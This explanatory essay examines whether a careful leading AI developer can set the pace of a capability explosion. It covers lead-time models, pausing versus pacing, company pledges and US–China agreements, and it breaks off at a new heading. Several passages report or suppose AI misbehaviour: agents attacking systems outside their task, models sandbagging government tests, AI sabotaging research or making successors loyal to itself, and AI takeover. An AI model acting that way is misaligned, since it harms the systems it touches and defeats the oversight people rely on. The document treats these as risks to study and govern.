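# Why good intentions in the leading AI group may not be enough to control the speed of a capability explosion

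## What it would mean to choose the speed of a capability explosion

A capability explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes far faster than before. Nobody knows how long the takeoff period would last. It runs from the point where AI automates research work to the point where it far exceeds top human experts, and it might take years or only months. The difference matters because legislatures, courts and safety testers would not speed up with AI. People who plan for advanced AI therefore often count on the leading developer to slow down at the right moment. That developer may sincerely want to slow down, but whether it can depends partly on how AI research works.

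### How AI research could speed itself up

AI companies run on computing power, or compute, which takes chips, data centres to hold them, and electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival countries' AI programmes, in which a company splits its compute among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. All three use the same chips, so a company that wants to slow down has to move chips out of capability research. In the paper's full-speed scenario, half the compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety.

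Capability research runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a new way of choosing the text a model learns from, and tries it in small experiments. Ideas that work there go into a training run, which uses a large share of the company's chips for weeks or months to adjust a new model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Afterwards, staff improve the model by training it a little more on selected examples, giving it tools, or writing software that guides it through long tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year. AI systems that do research could most directly speed up the improvement in algorithms, which depends more on ideas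 and experiments than on new data centres.

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. So once a model can do everything a company's researchers do, the company gains a huge artificial research staff almost at once. If that staff finds a way to run each copy on half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

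Davidson used a toy example to show when this loop accelerates. One AI worker writes three research papers in three months, and the findings double its efficiency, so the same hardware now runs two workers. The easy discoveries are gone, so the next doubling takes four papers. Two workers write four papers in two months, so progress has sped up even though discoveries got harder. If the next doubling had taken eight papers, it would have taken four months, and progress would have slowed. At six papers, it would have taken three months again, so the loop accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before.

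Which side of the line AI research falls on is an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Davidson used data on image-recognition software from the research group Epoch, which fell almost on the line, at slightly less than double. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even. On Davidson's account, even a loop that later dies down could make software progress ten times faster for a while.

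### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every such activity could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

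The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) addresses the speed of the explosion, which Good's argument leaves open. According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Most of that effort comes from people until a point Bostrom called the crossover. After that, most comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom called the takeoff from human level to radical superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, and judged a moderate or fast takeoff likely. Grace did not think the argument held, and considered its most controversial step to be the claim that progress before the crossover would either already be explosive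 or bring the crossover close.

Recent scenarios are mostly moderate in this sense. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from summer 2026, uses an example of a year and a half at full speed, and Gan uses the same figure.

Bostrom also suggested that the first project to go through takeoff could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, and that a head start of a few months might be enough. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, the crossover comes nine months in, and the leader starts six months ahead of the next project. The leader finishes at month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that such an advantage depends on very fast change, especially change that takes the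 world by surprise. Without that, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

A well-meaning project with a decisive advantage could go as slowly as it liked, because it could stop everyone else. But in Bostrom's example, the leading project gains that advantage when the takeoff period is over, and has only a head start while the speed can still be chosen.

### The assumption and its four premises

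MacAskill and Moorhouse state the hopeful assumption that a leading power with a strong lead could "comfortably use stabilising measures over the period of fastest change". Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, describes a related strategy called "burn the lead". The US government builds a lead of at least a year, then uses that time to have AI systems work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. In a weaker version, the companies do this themselves, gathering as much compute as they can so that they have time for alignment later. Marsh recommends neither version and thinks an international agreement to slow down would be much better than both.

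Grant the good intentions. For the leader's wish to set the pace, four things still have to hold:

1. The wish to slow survives competition. Davidson imagined a careful company that presses on because a less responsible one might get there first. It may not even know whether the danger is real, since outsiders can roughly track a rival's chips but not its progress in software.
2. The lead is large and it lasts. A developer three weeks ahead has three weeks to spend, and a thief who copies its model weights can take those away.
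3. The leading group acts as one. Executives, staff, investors and the home government all have some hold on a company's decisions, and they may not want caution at the same time.
4. The research process responds to its managers. Once AI systems do most of the research, an order to slow down has to take effect in work that people may no longer follow in detail.

Good intentions help satisfy the first premise, because a sincere wish withstands more pressure than a fake one. They don't help with the other three, since they don't lengthen the group's lead, unite a divided board, or give managers a better view of what thousands of AI workers are doing.

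### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the takeoff period takes T months at full speed and the leader has a lead of L months, meaning that a follower would need L months to reach the leader's present capability. The follower enters the takeoff period L months after the leader, so at full speed it finishes T + L months after the leader entered. A leader that wants to finish first must finish by then. If T = 18 and L = 6, the leader can take 24 months instead of 18. The same six-month lead would let it double the length of a six-month takeoff but add only 5 percent to a ten-year one.

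To stay ahead throughout, the leader must reach every level of capability before the follower does, so its delays up to any point cannot add up to more than its lead, L. It can use those months early or save them for later, but it can use them only once. One reason to save them is that progress may accelerate steeply. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so six more months at the end would triple the time for the second half. AI Futures Project also considers extra time most valuable late, because the risks are higher then and smarter AI systems can help with safety work.

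This calculation wrongly treats the follower's speed as independent of the leader's. Followers use the leader's published ideas and train their own models on the outputs of its products (distillation), and some steal from it. If the leader slows down, they have less to take. AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to slow US companies even without an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

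Gan puts the effect into a formula. Let G be the capability gap when the leader halts, *a* the ground the follower covers each month through its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower then catches up after

ln(1 + δG/*a*) / δ months.

Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 points ahead of a follower that is advancing 16.7 points a month. At constant speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But if 80 percent of its progress came from the leader, it slows as the gap shrinks, to about 10 points a month at the halfway mark and little more than 3 at the end. Catching up then takes about 12 months instead of six.

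Everything here depends on the 80 percent figure, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred it from AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower four to eight months behind would take roughly a year to catch a halted leader. In Gan's fuller model, where compute keeps growing, a follower that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader catches up in 12 months, and one that gets 41 percent catches up in 7.6 months. A follower that learns nothing from the leader but has equal compute takes only 4.4 months, less than the six-month lag, because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time.

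In theory, a leader willing to advance slowly can prolong the takeoff even further. As long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, the follower gets closer but never passes. In Gan's calibration, this takes under 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed, and extends the takeoff period from 18 months to about 47, far beyond T + L. But the approach is fragile because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. The leader would lose its lead after a single theft, or if the follower were somewhat better at its own research than Gan assumed.

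Theft, unlike slower learning, shortens the lead. A thief with enough chips can run the leader's model as soon as the weights arrive, which cuts L to almost nothing even if the thief's own research was weak. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* includes a table of factors that lengthen or shorten a lead, which lists spies, hacking, leaks and defections, as well as the income lost through secrecy. A developer that keeps its innovations to itself denies them to rivals but forgoes the money they would have earned, so projects that sell theirs may overtake it.

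### One company or the frontier, pacing or a pause

Suppose the leader is willing to lose its place and stops for good. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI anywhere, stays where it is until the follower catches up, then advances at the follower's speed. If that speed does not depend on the leader, the world reaches the end of the takeoff period at month T + L, as before. So a company can choose its own pace freely and still have only L months of influence over everyone else's. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." That is a little too strong if followers depend on the leader's work, as in Gan's model, but it is right about a follower that can make progress without that work.

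*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between companies. In the model, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and a common rule lengthens it to 69 months. When only one company adopts the pace the rule would have set, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, and the delay is much smaller. The T + L limit doesn't apply to a rule that binds all the companies, because no follower is then running at full speed.

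Slowing can mean a pause, which stops capability progress for a time, or pacing, which lets it continue below top speed. Usage varies, though. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* criticizes "pacing" as vague enough to cover many policies, and AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as the simplest of its four pacing options, a stopgap in which companies could use compute only to serve customers. The second option would have companies devote at least 70 percent of compute to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work. Of the other two, one would bar the newest models from AI research, and the other would cap the risk that outside assessors find at each company.

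The choice between pause and pacing affects the speed of the takeoff, because the supply of chips keeps growing while research is paused. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a leader that waits 36 months before starting needs only 3.6 more to finish. By the same equations, pausing for the first 12 months gives safety researchers a year to work, but the takeoff that follows takes about 11 months instead of 18, ending around month 23.

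## The case that a careful leader can set the pace

A developer with a lead can take time for safety research without falling behind. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but doesn't write on its behalf, gives a simple model of why that matters. Carlsmith compares the most powerful AI a developer has built so far with the developer's "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. In this model, the developer avoids disaster as long as its AI stays within that range.

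Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows the developer where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from going past that point until the range has widened. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it. Standing still doesn't remove any slime, but it gives the explorer with the lamp time to melt it.

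In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls a leader's use of its head start "burning a lead". The great advantage of this approach is that nobody else has to agree to it: "a single cautious actor can just do it." It also doesn't require a central authority strong enough to hold every developer back, and Carlsmith considers such an authority a danger in itself. But if everyone is racing, even to gain a lead they can burn, the lead may not provide much time.

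### A lead as a margin for safety

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made an influential version of the argument about countries. He expected that safety might require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or a large share of compute for alignment research. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for this. He thought that with a two-month lead, the US would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China, while a two-year lead would give it time to deal with problems as they came up. AI Futures Project estimates the current US lead at four to eight months, which is between these two cases.

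Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was unrealistic while the race was close. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, cheating on a treaty could win the race. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the US to secure a clear lead before making an agreement. Once China could see that it would lose, the US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on who could build it.

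This argument does little to show that a single company could set the pace. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leader is an alliance of democracies, and the US government runs the alliance's AI project. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028. Unlike a government, a company can't stop its domestic rivals from racing, so if it slows down it has to worry about them as well as China.

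### Amodei's race to the top

Aschenbrenner's leader gains time by staying well ahead of its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that a leader can also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". A company shows that responsible practices are workable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes others to adopt them. Rivals can also use the safety methods it publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei stresses that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

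Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But Amodei gives no figures, and is chief executive of a company that benefits if people believe the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suggests, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

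The race to the top works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy anyway, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy the leader's speed along with its safety practices. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place, especially since even the best current practices seem "woefully inadequate" to him.

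Slowing down is also much harder to spread by example than most safety practices, because a company that copies the leader's slowdown gives up a chance to overtake it. Letting in outside evaluators only means giving up some privacy, and it may help a company recruit. In his essay, Amodei proposes legislation in addition to some voluntary first steps by Anthropic. The legislation would control the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human contribution.

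### Fast to the threshold, then slow

A leader that can slow down for a few months has to choose when to do it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sums up a possible answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AI matches people in all areas, then being ready to pause before scaling it up and deploying it fully.

The argument starts from the cost of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most such deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Let *p* be the chance that launching AI today would kill everyone, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

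*t* = ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

or zero if that comes out negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which correspond to 40 and 1,400 remaining years of life. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by 20 percent a year, the best wait is about 7.3 years, and the risk at launch is just under 10 percent. If safety work cuts it by 90 percent a year, 1.7 years is enough. If the cut is only 1 percent a year, people do best by launching at once, because they would die of other causes faster than the technology became safer.

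Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Until the real system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope that the lessons carry over. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under this assumption, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases it is better to speed up beforehand, to reach the productive period sooner.

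The windfall is an assumption, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, gives reasons to expect something like it: findings about weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and capable AI can itself do alignment research. Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive also favours short waits. He notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory.

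Bostrom considers a frontrunner using its lead to pause "relatively attractive" compared with other ways of pausing. It requires no new regulator, and it can't easily become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear by then, the competitor may agree to stop too. But Bostrom also says that it's unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

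A badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. It may shift work to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if it exempts national security. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause and cause a more explosive advance when it ends. A strict pause might also require controls that tend towards totalitarianism, or might never end. Several of these dangers apply mainly to pauses that governments impose. Bostrom makes no policy recommendation, because the models assume that somebody can choose the timing, and nobody has full control of it.

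### What a year of delay might achieve

AI Futures Project estimates that, in its 18-month example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance might fall to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. The group doesn't say how much delay this would involve, but its estimate of how long China would take to catch up allows for about a year of delay.

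The group offers these rough figures "for the sake of example". It converts the 40 percent into a risk of about 1 percent per month for each of three companies. That figure is right if takeoff still lasts 18 months, but if it stretches to 30, the average is closer to 0.6 percent. Delay would not account for the whole improvement, because a cap on risk would also encourage companies to withdraw misbehaving models, spend more on monitoring, and choose safer designs even if they cost more to run.

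AI Futures Project assumes throughout that the US government enforces the rules, though it thinks agreements between companies or state laws might be enough for some of its proposals. A company acting alone would achieve much less. If the three companies carry equal and independent risks, each has a 37 percent chance of causing a takeover at full speed and a 16 percent chance under the cap. The total risk is 40 percent if all three comply, but still about 67 percent if only one does and the others continue at full speed.

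The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has an ending in which the leading US company slows down and regains control of its AI. Even there, the government helps by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to move computing power from US rivals to the company.

### How to spend the year

Gan turned AI Futures Project's judgements into a formal model in a second 2026 paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model assumes two dangers: an AI system of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it runs, and each step to a stronger system adds a danger that depends only on the size of the step. Going slowly therefore prolongs the first danger without reducing the second. Slowing down helps if people learn something in the extra time that makes later systems safer.

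Gan fits these numbers by adding up the danger over the takeoff period into a total *H*, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). *H* is 1.386 for a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and 0.511 for a 40 percent chance. Gan assumes that the drop from 75 to 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent of compute. To produce that drop, each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Twelve months of research then cut *H* from 1.386 to 0.493, and running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511.

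The benefit of a 12-month pause depends heavily on what the company does with the chips it stops using for capability research. If they go to safety research, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and the pause leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent. If they all go to serving customers, the company still learns about safety from watching its deployed models, but only at half the usual rate. Gan's equations then give a chance of about 57 percent.

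AI Futures Project and Bostrom both expect extra time to help most late in development. In Gan's basic scenario, it helps most at the start. An extra month reduces *H* by about

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* the danger still ahead, and *w* the danger of running the current model while waiting. At the start, nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly harmless, so a month of research at the usual rate saves 0.117. By month 15.9 it saves nothing. After that, waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the model in use is already dangerous and there is less left to protect against.

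Gan also tested the case for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time moves to month 2, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. When both are true, it moves to month 9, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom's windfall could be much larger than a threefold improvement, in which case waiting would gain more. A leader that saves its lead for the end is therefore counting on researchers to learn far more from the final systems than from the ones they already have.

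In Gan's safest plan, the company uses all its chips for safety research for a year. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the full-speed path of capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as the 40 percent figure implies, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Another plan serves customers sooner. It starts with 7.5 months of pure safety research and then gives customers about 39 percent of compute. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about half of the value they would have received over the first two years.

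### What the view needs to be true

Extra time helps only if safety research makes the model safer, and nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes it. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous for a monthly risk limit of about 1.6 percent per company, so researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. If the company used all its chips for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the whole task would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. If research doesn't reduce the danger at all, slowing down by giving capability research a small share of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

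Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a head start would not help. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that fixing this would normally take a great deal of trial and error, for which there is no room. If they are right, a well-meaning leader would need far more than a year. Gan's figures are not evidence against this view, because Gan worked backwards from a guess that the time would help. The leader's job would be easier if the starting risk were much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts that risk at 5 to 10 percent.

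The leader also has to recognise when to slow down. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five. Tests like these can identify a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent one. The leader then has to be willing to act on a bad result, even though rivals may not have run the test.

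The leader has to keep its lead until it reaches the threshold. Bostrom's advice to hurry there could work against this, because if every developer follows it, nobody gains much of a lead to use for slowing down. The leader also has to be able to afford the delay. In Gan's model, compute grows just as fast when customers get nothing, and the safest plan depends on that growth. A real company buys much of its compute with money from customers and investors, so the plan might cut off its supply of chips. Gan also assumes that the company follows its plan, which requires its leadership to stay united and its research to slow down on command.

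Finally, the followers' AI has to be safe too. The main version of Gan's model includes no danger after the leader completes takeoff, because it assumes that a top-expert-level AI still under human control can help with whatever comes next. But a follower may reach the same level a few months later without having done the same safety work. Aschenbrenner's answer is a deal that the losers have little choice but to accept, and Amodei's is that rivals will already have adopted the leader's methods. Both require the leader to use its lead to influence other developers before they catch up.

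## The case that only shared or enforced limits can set the pace

Many people at the leading AI companies think no single company can set the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They include the kind of leaders who would have to order a slowdown at their own companies, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

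The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the systems' capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't ask for a slowdown now or say what should trigger one, so people who disagree about both could sign.

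Some signers added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing had to be international to work, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

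The signers know this pressure firsthand, but they may also have reasons to overstate it. If a company can't slow down alone, it's hard to blame for continuing at full speed. The leader would also lose less under a rule for everyone than by slowing down alone, because it would keep its lead. A better argument for their view, which doesn't depend on their testimony, is that even a company that resists all the pressure and stops can hold back the frontier only until a follower catches up.

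### Promises with conditions

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it just let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic therefore expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too, and if they could all verify this. It also promises to help build the verification systems. Until those systems exist, the pledge does not require Anthropic to slow down.

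Favaro and Clark think a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The developers would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, and they would need a way to detect cheating. Detection is harder than in nuclear arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that continues in secret may take the lead. The US and the Soviet Union verified compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Favaro and Clark note that such arrangements took decades to build.

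A single company could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would achieve much less, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they want. The company would lose its lead only if the pause lasted longer than that lead. Their point about deliberation is harder to answer, because three months might be enough to fix a flaw in a model, but a legislature would struggle to write and pass a law in that time.

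In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) leaves more room for companies to act alone. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. But he also wants governments to turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, public agencies or international bodies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise proposes that democratic governments, rather than any one company, decide the pace.

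Pachocki's essay also illustrates the pressure that the employees describe. He doesn't suggest that greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole, but OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI that others build, which is a reason why even a careful developer might hurry.

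About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan for the whole industry. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Two things persuaded him that it was now time to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

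1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
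3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed only to the first step, which it will take whatever its rivals do. It also wants governments to require that step of other frontier companies. Letting evaluators in does not itself slow Anthropic's research, though it would help outsiders check a later promise to slow down. The second step depends on Anthropic's rivals and probably on government support, and the third depends on foreign governments.

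### Rules within one country

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could start pacing American companies today with almost no preparation. Domestic rules don't need a foreign government's consent, and the US could relax them if China came close to taking the lead. The group estimates that domestic rules could provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

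Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, since most projects will probably mix the two. A company that had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety could call almost anything safety research. AI Futures Project would therefore make it publish the code and results. The company could still use those chips for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with about 5 percent of compute and raising the share once the rules work.

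The rule against using the newest models for AI research would exclude any model that finished training in the previous nine months. The limit matters most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. The rule would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or make the next model loyal to themselves.

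Companies could try to get around such rules. They could generate training data before a pause to use afterwards, or deliberately make their models underperform on the government's tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies could enforce domestic rules well enough. But American auditors have no access to Chinese companies, so the US as a whole faces the same limit as a single careful leader.

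### A deal between the US and China

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes how governments might remove that limit. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the deal could work even if each government expects the other to cheat.

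The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. Next, they look for existing chips by locating large data centres and checking sales records. AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. The governments then move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor the other's work. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

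*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario in which training stops everywhere, then resumes under Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. This weakens the motive for racing, because a company gains little from finding a better algorithm if its competitors get it too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

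The two countries also agree on a limit to how capable AI may be, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and have AI systems of that level work on alignment until about 2040. Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, notes that US output grows by a little over 80 percent a year in the scenario. By the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

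Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares many American worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The deal is harder for the US to accept for the same reason. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that China would nearly catch up in compute and get the best algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now.

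The plan aims to finish within a decade or two because the deal can't last indefinitely. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make small hidden projects more dangerous. Arms control agreements also tend to break down over time. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

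*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter deal, in which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. People would keep using today's safe applications. This would leave more time to solve alignment, but the agreement would have to last until alignment was solved.

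Verification may be the easier part of such a deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, but finds that some rules would be hard to verify for technical and political reasons, such as detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Plan A, by contrast, relies mainly on large data centres, which stay in one place and use a lot of electricity.

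Even if each government can see exactly what the other is doing, they still have to agree on what to do next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no decision procedures. Suppose American experts think a new model is safe enough to raise the limit and Chinese experts disagree. Inspectors can confirm what both countries are running, but they can't settle that dispute, which leaves open Favaro and Clark's question of who adjudicates.

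### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival governments might also limit a leader's speed without any agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that seemed about to gain overwhelming superiority in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its work. They might start with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying to race ahead.

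The leader's motives hardly matter here. A careful American project on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China if it succeeded, because the US could then dominate, and also if it failed, because the AI might then be impossible to control. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop it even if they thought its managers were decent people. A slower pace might reassure them, but only if they could see it. The proposal therefore calls for rivals to have some view into each other's data centres. It also calls for clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, and for data centres far from cities.

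The threat works only if a rival notices the danger in time and is willing to act. Progress in software is hard to see from outside, and automated research could make it very fast. The rival may wait until it has lost the chance to act, or strike too early and start a war over a false alarm. Deterrence between states also does little about competition between companies in the same country. Anthropic and OpenAI can't threaten to bomb each other's data centres, so they could keep racing until a foreign government intervened.

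### Who checks a well-meaning company

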